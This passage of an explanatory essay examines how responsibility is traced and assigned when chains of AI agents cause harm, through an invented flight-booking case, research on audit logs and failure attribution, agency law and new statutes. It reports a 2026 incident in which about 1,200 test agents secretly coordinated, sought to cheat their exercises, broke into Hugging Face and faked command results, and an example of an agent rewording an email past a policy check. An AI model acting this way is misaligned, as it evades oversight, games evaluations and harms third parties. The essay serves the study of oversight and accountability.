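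The investigator needs all four records. If the assistant's message is missing, the investigator can't tell a fault by the assistant from one by the booking agent. To check a rule such as "stay within the limit you received", an auditor needs certain fields, here the amount and the limit. Nian and colleagues prove that if any required field is missing from every relevant entry, compliance is undecidable, no matter how many other entries the log contains.

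If the investigator suspects the bank, they also need a signed or acknowledged copy of the booking agent's request, since the bank could claim the agent asked for 1,900 euros.

Failed attempts belong in the comparison too. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. An investigator who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. If Carol's bank asks customers to confirm payments over 1,000 euros, an investigator would want to know that the booking agent first requested 1,900 euros and, after the bank stopped that payment, requested 950 euros twice.

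Step 4 is straightforward for the account service because it is ordinary software. The bank can correct the decimal point, run the same request again and see a charge of 190 euros. For the assistant, the investigator has to ask what the booking agent would have done if it had received the limit. If Bob's agent regularly exceeds the limits it receives, restoring this one might have changed nothing.

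The question in step 4 also has too many true answers. Dana would have kept her money if the airline had sold cheaper seats, or if she had stayed home. The investigator therefore considers only mismatches from step 3, where somebody departed from an instruction, a promise or a rule.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Step 2 works only as well as the records allow. Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well the records support it. Every relevant action has a true chain of responsibility, from the program that acted to the person who began the job. The recovered chain is the part that an auditor can trace in the records from that program without a break.

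```
attribution completeness   = actions with a fully recovered chain / all actions
attribution chain depth    = total length of recovered chains / all actions
```

The invented log below lists four actions from a version of the booking in which the fare buyer pays. A question mark stands for a name missing from the records.

| Action | True chain | Chain in the records | True length | Recovered length |
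|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | assistant, Dana | assistant, Dana | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for fares | booking agent, assistant, Dana | booking agent, assistant, Dana | 3 | 3 |
| Charge the account | fare buyer, booking agent, assistant, Dana | fare buyer, ?, assistant, Dana | 4 | 1 |
| Send the ticket | booking agent, assistant, Dana | booking agent, assistant, ? | 3 | 2 |

The records preserve the whole chain for two of the four actions, so attribution completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. The recovered lengths add up to 8, so attribution chain depth is 8/4, or 2. With perfect records, the depth would be 12/4, or 3.

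The charge has a recovered length of only 1, although the records contain three of its four names. This is harsh but reasonable, because without a record of the booking agent nobody can show how authority passed from the assistant to the fare buyer. The averages also don't show that the worst gap is in the one action Dana complains about. Chain depth is hard to compare between systems, because a system with long chains can score higher than one with short chains while losing more names.

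A company also has to know the true chains to calculate either number. This is possible in a test, where it knows which agents it started, but not after an incident in which the names are missing. Both measures count only names, so a log could score perfectly on completeness and still leave out the 300-euro limit.

### What Nian and colleagues tested

The researchers don't report either measure in their experiments. They ran three separate studies, all with tools they built themselves, and none follows an audit from start to finish.

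The first study looked for weaknesses before agents run. A program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. These problems matter for attribution because insecure software produces untrustworthy records, but the study didn't measure how well anyone could trace an action. The count may also include false positives. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it set aside 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions the privileges that the scanner had flagged.

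The second study tested Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis checks every call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and signs a record of what it did. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to answer. But Aegis records only the program that made the call and its session, not the full chain of agents before it. For Dana's booking, its record would be good evidence of what the booking agent asked the bank to do, but would show little about the assistant.

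The third study tested a method for working out which agent wrote which passage when the logs are gone and only the agents' final text is left. The method slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can later trace passages to agents. In teams of four to six agents, it identified the right agent for 82 to 87 percent of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it scored 21.5 to 24.5 percent on a measure of attribution to agents, while competing methods scored at most 4.2 percent.

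That is an improvement, but the method is right less than a quarter of the time, so nobody should use it to assign a 1,900-euro loss. It also can't show who moved money, and it works only if the companies marked their agents' text from the start. The method might help if someone had copied the assistant's instruction into an email and deleted the original.

### Finding the agent and the step automatically

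Even complete records are slow to read. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether language models could do the reading. They collected failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had tried to answer difficult real-world questions. An algorithm built most of these systems by assembling a team of agents for each question. One of them, Magentic-One, was a mature, hand-designed system with agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files.

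Their definition of the culprit is a formal version of step 4. Let τ be the full sequence of actions in a failed run, and let Z(τ) be 1 for failure and 0 for success. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust everything after it. Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

```
Z(τ) = 1   and   Z(τ′) = 0
```

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. This suits a developer deciding where to start repairs, but it is less suitable for a dispute. Suppose the assistant dropped Dana's limit and the account service then skipped the bank's own confirmation for payments over 1,000 euros. Correcting either mistake would have saved her money, but the rule attributes the failure only to the assistant. The definition also assumes that later agents act correctly once the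 mistake is fixed, and Alice's company would certainly dispute that Bob's agent would have done so.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels before they discussed them. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then searched for the same agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly judging which half of the log contained the mistake. The figures below average the results for both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

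| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The model was much better than chance at identifying the agent responsible, but its best method for finding the step barely beat a random choice. Reading the whole log helped it compare the agents, but it had trouble locating a single step in a long text. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models designed for longer reasoning, did not do consistently better.

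The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. For Magentic-One, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. Bob's company could use a result like this to decide which agent to repair, even if the method was wrong about Dana's booking.

These models are old as of late 2026, so the percentages are a baseline that current models may exceed. Nian and colleagues cite newer work, including AgentRx, which diagnoses failures from records of what agents did, and CatchBench, which compares how well people can detect failures before, during and after a run.

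The most demanding test in 2026 was the investigation of a real incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had AI agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages to whoever wrote them. The AI agents found the exact action behind 93 of the messages, even though the transcripts, which record everything an agent did, often ran to millions of tokens. Deciding which of many acts was decisive is harder than tracing a message, and the investigators still found the AI agents they used unreliable on questions of judgment.

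### About 1,200 agents and one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and used the messages to look for ways to cheat on the test. While doing so, many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

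Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their material came from two sources:

- 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning that each agent wrote as it worked

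Nobody could read all of the material in six days, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock.

To find the agents that used the board, OpenAI searched the transcripts for the board's address and got 1,196 matches. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the transcripts and flagged about 700 agents as participants because they had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly meant to help the attack. These include both agents that coordinated the attack and agents that may have helped only briefly. The investigators give no error rate for the sorting, so the count is best treated as a rough estimate.

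Wijk and colleagues are more confident that they had nearly all the relevant agents, because they tested this. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript in the set, although OpenAI later found three more. Most of the activity was evidently missing, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set. They repeated the test on that set, which produced the 93 traced messages. They conclude that the agents in the fuller set wrote well over 95 percent of the messages, and that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90 percent of those agents' activity on the board. Any investigator who depends on a company's selection of records could run the same check.

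The agents had trouble telling who had written a message, because anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. At least 19 published keys that day, but one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could usually match a name to one agent because they had the transcript in which the agent wrote the message.

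The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7 percent, contained command results that agents had faked. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but their search missed at least one known example, so the true number is probably higher.

### Inferring why the agents joined

To study motives, Wijk and colleagues took the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and tagged the reasons that each agent had expressed, often several per agent:

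| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the software that the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

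When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis labeled around 60 percent of agents as trying to learn about the scoring and roughly 30 percent as looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail and warn that the two motives often overlapped. The sample also covers only one hour, and agents that joined earlier may have had other motives.

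Written reasoning is better evidence of motive than a list of actions because it can show, for example, that an agent knew an attack was outside its task. But an agent may leave out a reason, and an analyst may read the text too kindly. Wijk and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Sol studied an agent, it often adopted that agent's viewpoint. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

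Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst makes this worse, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that this method would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together. Another asked whether the investigators could have used models from other developers. That would be a sensible precaution, and an investigator of Dana's booking could also avoid using the model behind Bob's agent.

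Readers also objected to OpenAI's control over the investigation, because the company set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also reconstructs the agents' activity, and the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. But OpenAI drew on the METR investigation for its analysis, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

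### Failures that no single agent produced

It is hard to say which agent caused the attack. One agent asked the others to look for access to Hugging Face, another found it, and a third became a leading coordinator after the attack began. Only 25 of the 100 newcomers mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so chains of delegation explain only part of how the attack grew.

Removing one of these agents might not have prevented the attack, since the agents often had the same idea independently. Two of them invented personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart, apparently without knowing of each other. Changing the agents' environment seems more likely to have helped, because the impossible exercises pushed them towards cheating and a shared software store let them find each other.

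In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from agent interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. They distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

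The setting also affects who can investigate. OpenAI ran all the agents in the July incident and could collect their transcripts. The companies in Dana's case could agree in advance to share records after a complaint. On the open internet, half the agents involved may belong to companies nobody can identify.

Suppose Dana sets no price limit this time and asks only for a flight to Lisbon on Friday. Two hundred booking agents are looking at the same flight for different customers, and each briefly reserves a seat while it compares fares. The airline's pricing agent treats each reservation as demand and raises the fare by 8 euros. The fare rises from 300 to 1,900 euros, and Dana's agent buys the ticket at that price.

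Every agent did what its instructions allowed. Without one of the booking agents, Dana would have paid 1,892 euros. Under Zhang and colleagues' test, no mistake was decisive, because no single correction would have turned the failure into a success. But the fare would have stayed at 300 euros if the airline had ignored temporary reservations when it set prices. In such cases, the investigator should apply step 4 to shared rules and systems as well as to agents.

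Outcomes of this kind also require records with a different structure. Nian and colleagues replace the delegation chain with a network, in which an arrow runs from one component to another if the first one's output influenced what the second one did. In Dana's case, arrows would run from all 200 booking agents to the pricing agent and from there back to Dana's agent. A delegation chain would leave out the other 199 booking agents, because none of them held any of Dana's authority.

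### Running the agent again

Step 4 is to work out what would have happened otherwise. The obvious way is to correct the instruction and run the agent again, which works for the bank's decimal point but less well for a language model. A model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same instruction can lead to a different purchase. Reid and colleagues point out that models are also sensitive to small changes in wording and can lose track of a task over a long text. Conditions will also have changed by the time of the rerun. In January, the airline's website no longer offers October's fares, so the investigator has to give the agent the website's recorded answers from the original day.

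One run therefore proves little, but many runs can give a probability. Suppose the investigator runs Bob's agent 100 times with the assistant's message as sent, without a limit, and 100 times with the limit restored. It buys a ticket for more than 300 euros in 60 of the runs without the limit and in 3 of the runs with it. If the limit never causes an expensive purchase, it would have prevented this share of them:

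```
(60 − 3) / 60 = 95%
```

That would be strong evidence against the assistant. But if the limit had reached Bob's agent in October and the agent had ignored it, the same 3 percent would mean only that the fault is rare, because obeying the limit in 97 runs in January doesn't change the fact that the agent made the purchase in October.

An investigator can repeat the test only with the same version of the model, its full instructions and the recorded answers from other systems. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could study what its agents had written, but they couldn't test how the model would have behaved if the exercises had been possible.

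## Deciding which person or organisation answers

Suppose the investigation into Dana's booking has established what went wrong and everyone accepts the findings, but Dana still hasn't got her money back. Alice's assistant dropped the 300-euro limit when it rewrote Dana's request, and reruns suggest that Bob's booking agent would have kept to the limit if it had received one. Bob's agent also bears some blame, because it found economy seats for 280 euros but bought a non-refundable business-class seat for 1,900 without asking anyone.

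The facts leave several questions open. Alice's terms of service may make customers bear the cost of mistaken purchases, but a court might not enforce them. Somebody has to judge whether a careful booking company would have asked before spending 1,900 euros. Alice's company may also have no money. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, separates attribution from settlement, which determines the consequences, financial or otherwise.

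The party that explains the loss may also differ from the party that pays for it. Only Alice's company can explain why its assistant shortened the message, but Bob's company might end up refunding Dana.

### Dividing the 1,600 euros

Dana was willing to spend 300 euros, so the dispute is about the other 1,600. The table shows who would bear that sum under six rules, before the companies recover anything from each other. The split by fault is invented and assumes a court puts three-quarters of the fault on Alice's company and one-quarter on Bob's.

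| Rule | Dana | Alice's company | Bob's company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the task pays | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm that deployed the user's agent pays | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm whose sub-agent overspent pays | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| The developer of the model pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Each firm pays according to its fault | 0 | 1,200 | 400 | 0 |
| Alice's and Bob's companies are jointly liable | 0 | up to 1,600 | up to 1,600 | 0 |

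Making Dana pay would give users a reason to write clear instructions, but hers were already clear. She could only protect herself by checking every purchase, and then having an agent book her flights would save her little work.

Economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a price limit gets lost once in 10,000 bookings and costs 1,600 euros each time, an average of 16 cents per booking. Alice's company could prevent this for 1 cent per booking by copying the limit into a separate field. Bob's company could prevent it for 5 cents by asking for confirmation of expensive purchases. Alice's company should then bear the loss, because it would spend 1 cent to avoid losing 16. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses this principle to argue that users are often the wrong people to hold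 liable, since they may be unable to spot or fix a defect in an agent. In practice nobody knows the costs this precisely, and the answer changes with the fault. If a supplier had quoted the wrong fare, Alice's company could have done little about it.

Holding Alice's company liable is also convenient for Dana, who has a contract with it and may never have heard of Bob. But Gabison and Xian point out that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents. Bob's agent, for example, would keep buying business-class seats. So Alice's company needs a contract that lets it recover some of the money from Bob's company.

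If Bob's company had to pay everything, the loss would fall on the buyer, which made the smaller mistake in this case.

The case for holding the model's developer accountable is stronger if the same model drops price limits from requests at many companies, because those companies may be unable to fix it. If Alice's company had instructed the model to shorten every request, the developer could reasonably blame that instruction. There may also be more than one developer. *AI Agents are not ready* distinguishes the firm that trains a model, the firm that hosts it and the firm that builds an agent around it, whereas a human agent is one person.

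Whether a company's care affects its liability depends on whether a court treats its software as a product or a service. In the United States, a company that makes a defective product is usually liable however careful it was, while a company that provides a service is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian say that software has features of both and that courts decide case by case. They expect agents to look more like services as the agents become more autonomous.

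Courts tend to avoid dividing the loss by fault, though it seems fairest, because the shares are hard to estimate. When they can't separate the causes, they often make the parties jointly and severally liable, which means Dana can collect the whole sum from either company and leave the two to settle the split between themselves. This matters most if Alice's company is bankrupt. Dana could then collect the full 1,600 euros from Bob's company, three-quarters of it for the other company's mistake, instead of the 400 she would get if each company owed only its own share. Bob's company therefore has a good reason to keep detailed records, since they are its best evidence that it should pay only a quarter.

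### Sub-agents in agency law

People delegated work to each other long before software did, and the common law has rules for it. US courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of those rules. As the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define it, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. ("Principal" is narrower here than in computer security, where it can mean a machine.)

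Section 3.15 of the *Restatement* defines a subagent as a person an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

Suppose Alice and Bob are people. Dana hires Alice to arrange her trip, and Alice hires Bob to buy the ticket. If Bob overspends, Dana can hold Alice responsible without showing that Alice chose Bob badly, and Alice can then hold Bob responsible. The draft by Bucci and colleagues works in much the same way, with each party answering to the one that delegated to it.

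Alice can avoid this responsibility by introducing Bob to Dana and letting Dana hire him directly. Bob is then Dana's own agent. A company that runs an assistant has an incentive to put such an arrangement in its terms of service, so Dana's rights may depend on terms she has not read.

The rule in section 3.15 protects the principal, but California has a different rule for outsiders. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts. If Alice had lawfully appointed Bob, and he reserved fifty seats and abandoned them, the airline couldn't use this section to hold her responsible. Dana could still complain to Alice about her own ticket, because Dana is the principal.

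Agency law also has a test for instructions that leave something out. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and is told nothing about cost. The assistant chooses a $150 courier when others charge $100 and $75. The choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person with the same information could have believed that the employer would agree.

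Bob received the message "Book a flight to Lisbon", with no limit and no mention of urgency. He could reasonably have believed that Dana would accept 280 euros, and perhaps 400. He had much less reason to believe that she wanted a non-refundable business-class seat at nearly seven times the economy fare. On this test, the missing limit explains Bob's mistake but does not fully excuse it.

### Why software is not a legal agent

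These rules apply to people and organisations. As Powell explains, only a person can legally be a principal or an agent, and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Gabison and Xian add that agency requires consent from both sides, which current language-model agents can't give. A program also can't pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II*.

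Legally, then, the booking agent is a tool, and only Alice's and Bob's companies could be agents. The booking agent's signed acknowledgment that it has accepted a job is useful evidence only because Bob's company chose to let the program sign on its behalf.

In a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and held it liable.

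Even so, according to Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, many scholars want to borrow from agency law and many others are sceptical. Supporters might borrow at least three things.

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) proposes applying respondeat superior, the doctrine that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. It argues that AI systems resemble agents more than they resemble products, animals or legal persons. If courts adopted this, Bob's company would answer for the booking agent even if it had supervised the program well. The analogy works less well for the assistant, because Dana gives it instructions and Alice's company runs it, so either could be the "employer".

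Gabison and Xian discuss how a company can be liable for its own carelessness as an employer, either for choosing an agent without reasonable checks or for failing to supervise one. They think courts are more likely to ask about supervision when an AI agent picks other agents by itself, since no person made the choice. The level of supervision needed depends on the risk. In their example, booking a holiday needs less supervision than designing a library and ordering the materials.

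Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against, rather than as law to apply directly to software. For example, a human agent owes the principal loyalty, and they find nothing equivalent in how developers currently train AI systems to follow human values. A loyal booking agent would have to ignore any commission Bob's company earns on business-class seats. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain themselves so that a user can correct or prevent an action. This approach could well reduce bad purchases, but unlike the employer analogy, it doesn't establish who pays for Dana's.

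### What the statutes provide in December 2026

California has made the lesson of the Air Canada case a general rule. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Labour unions supported it, while the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

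The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence but doesn't by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *California AB 316*, notes that they can also point to the fault of other people or companies. If Dana sued in California, Bob's company couldn't tell the court that its agent had acted on its own. But it could say that the limit never arrived, and produce the assistant's message to prove it.

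The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

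The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. If a faulty agent had deleted Dana's family photographs, she might have a claim. Because her loss is an overpriced ticket, she has to rely on her contract with Alice's company or on other national law. The directive also doesn't cover her assistant because it was on the market in October, before the new rules applied.

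The EU's AI Act contains logging duties that would help with evidence, but they apply to high-risk AI systems. Dana probably can't rely on them, because the uses that the Act lists as high-risk include recruitment and credit scoring but not booking flights. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide and use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would be long enough for a complaint in January about a purchase in October. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

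### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent attempt to make a company answer for its agents is a lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance.

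The complaint gives little weight to the agents' autonomy and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It alleges that the company removed protections during testing, ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

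California wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, however, accuses the company of refusing to provide details of the other incidents.

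No court has ruled on these claims. If the state's approach succeeds, a judge wouldn't have to decide which of roughly 700 agents made the decisive move, which is the hardest part of the investigation. The judge would instead examine what OpenAI's managers decided to test, where, and under whose supervision. Dana could similarly argue that Alice's company was wrong to let its assistant pass on access to her account with no limit attached, whatever the assistant did with her message.

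### Taking on liability or asking again

Courts work slowly, and few people would sue over 1,600 euros. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose settling the matter in advance, with what they call liability firebreaks. These are points in a delegation chain, fixed by contract, where an agent has two options:

1. It takes on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against failures by sub-agents.
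2. It stops and asks the human for fresh authority.

They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, which would include buying a non-refundable ticket. Suppose the assistant reaches a firebreak at 10:38, just before it brings in the booking agent. If the assistant goes ahead, Alice's company owes Dana the 1,600 euros regardless of which agent erred. If it stops, it might ask Dana, "May Bob's booking agent charge your account, with no upper limit?" Dana would probably notice the problem.

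The first option gives Alice's company a strong reason to test Bob's agent before using it. It gives Bob's company a reason to improve only if Alice's company can pass on the cost. Tomašev and colleagues call the liability "non-transitive", and if that meant Alice's company could never pass on the cost, sub-agents would again have no incentive to be careful. But they say elsewhere that a party that pays for its delegate's failure can seek recourse under its contract with the delegate. They therefore seem to mean that Dana can claim only against Alice's company, which can then seek to recover the money from Bob's.

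The second option is too easy for the company, which will display a button rather than owe 1,600 euros. Each time Dana clicks "yes", more of the risk passes to her. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue" and want confirmation requests only where the stakes or the uncertainty justify them. The contract would also have to limit what a click means, so that Dana's approval of Bob's agent for a purchase of up to 300 euros doesn't cover one for 1,900.

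Companies may not offer firebreaks unless someone requires them to. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in competitive markets to skip expensive safety checks to be faster and cheaper, and they call for mandatory checks on financial transactions.

Then there is the question of money. Tomašev and colleagues write of the agent taking on liability, but the assistant has no bank account. Its promise to insure Dana is worth only as much as the company, insurer or deposit behind it. One of their solutions is a deposit that an agent's side pays before starting work and forfeits if it fails. Using the invented figures from above, one can work out how large the deposit would have to be:

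```
To repay Dana in full                              1,600 euros
To make a 5-cent check worthwhile for Bob          0.05 × 10,000 = 500 euros
Total for 5,000 open bookings, at 1,600 each       8,000,000 euros
```

A deposit of 50 euros would be too small to cover Dana's loss or to give Bob's company a reason to run the check. Skipping the check would save the company 5 cents per booking and cost it an average of half a cent. A full deposit would protect Dana but tie up 8 million euros, which perhaps only a large travel company could manage. Insurance needs far less capital because the average loss is 16 cents per booking, but the insurer has to charge careless companies more, or they lose the incentive to check.

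The scheme also requires anyone who disputes a result to post a matching deposit. Dana has just lost 1,900 euros and would have to find more money before anyone heard her complaint.

### A record that follows the agent

*RAILS* puts more weight on reputation. Before a job starts, the parties sign a machine-readable statement of what the agent has to achieve, such as "Lisbon, at most 300 euros". Afterwards, a panel of verifiers examines the evidence. The verifiers may be programs that check receipts, language models that judge quality, or people. The system combines their verdicts into a decision on whether the agent did the job, who was at fault and how large the loss was. It then instructs payment systems to release a fee, take collateral or apply a penalty. The decision stays provisional until certain conditions are met, including the end of the appeal period.

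The result also goes into the agent's "Clearing Passport", a record of its reliability that the system consults before later jobs. The evidence can include hand-overs between agents, so a poor choice of delegate can count against the agent that made it. If the booking agent gives the payment to a careless fare buyer, the failure stays on the booking agent's record even after the fare buyer shuts down.

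Reputation is a useful complement to a firebreak. A firebreak makes Alice's company pay for one bad booking, while Bob's company loses future business if it has a bad record, even if the loss from a booking was too small for anyone to pursue. Reputation can also influence an agent that has no assets, as long as its owner wants more work for it.

Reputation has weaknesses that money doesn't. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan keep a separate Passport for each agent, so Bob's company could retire an agent with a bad record and register a new one, unless the record is also attached to the company. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Buying ten thousand bus tickets without a mistake is little evidence of how an agent will handle an unlimited payment account. A lower score for Bob's agent also doesn't give Dana her money back.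 For that, *RAILS* needs collateral or a solvent company, as a firebreak does.

The outcome also depends on which promise the system examines. Like SARC, *RAILS* can't check a limit that the assistant dropped before Alice's and Bob's companies signed their statement, so Dana needs a separate statement with Alice's company that includes her 300-euro limit. The main guarantee in *RAILS* is that no significant payment may rest on evidence below a quality standard the parties set in advance. Even excellent evidence that Bob's agent received no limit doesn't establish whether the agent should have asked for one.

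### When too many parties are responsible

An older objection to these rules is that responsibility disappears when enough people share it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Each participant contributes a little and can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that systems of agents make this worse because the decision, the evidence and the responsibility are spread across several parties. Solozobov lists six kinds of information that an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision. In a theoretical comparison, simple rule-based software provides five by design and systems of agents provide none. This seems too pessimistic for a booking with signed hand-overs and complete message records.

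But good records don't always help. When 200 booking agents drove up the fare by reserving seats on the same flight, Dana lost 1,600 euros. If the loss is divided by cause, each agent's share is 8 euros, and Dana won't pursue 200 claims for 8 euros each. Joint liability would let her demand the full 1,600 euros from one company that caused only 8 euros of the loss, which is hard to defend when that company followed every rule.

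One reply is to assign responsibility by role before anything goes wrong. The airline runs the pricing agent and is the only party that could have prevented the whole increase alone. That makes it a reasonable choice, even though it caused the loss no more directly than the others did. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on a similar idea.

Gabison and Xian suggest that if groups of interacting agents harm outsiders too often, courts may treat using them as a risky activity and hold the companies involved liable no matter how careful they were. This harsher rule would give more victims a remedy, but it could also discourage companies from using several agents where they work well. The companies would still have to divide the damages among themselves.

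### Blaming the nearest human

When many people contribute to a failure, responsibility can end up with nobody, but companies may also blame whoever is convenient. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the second outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company that built it.

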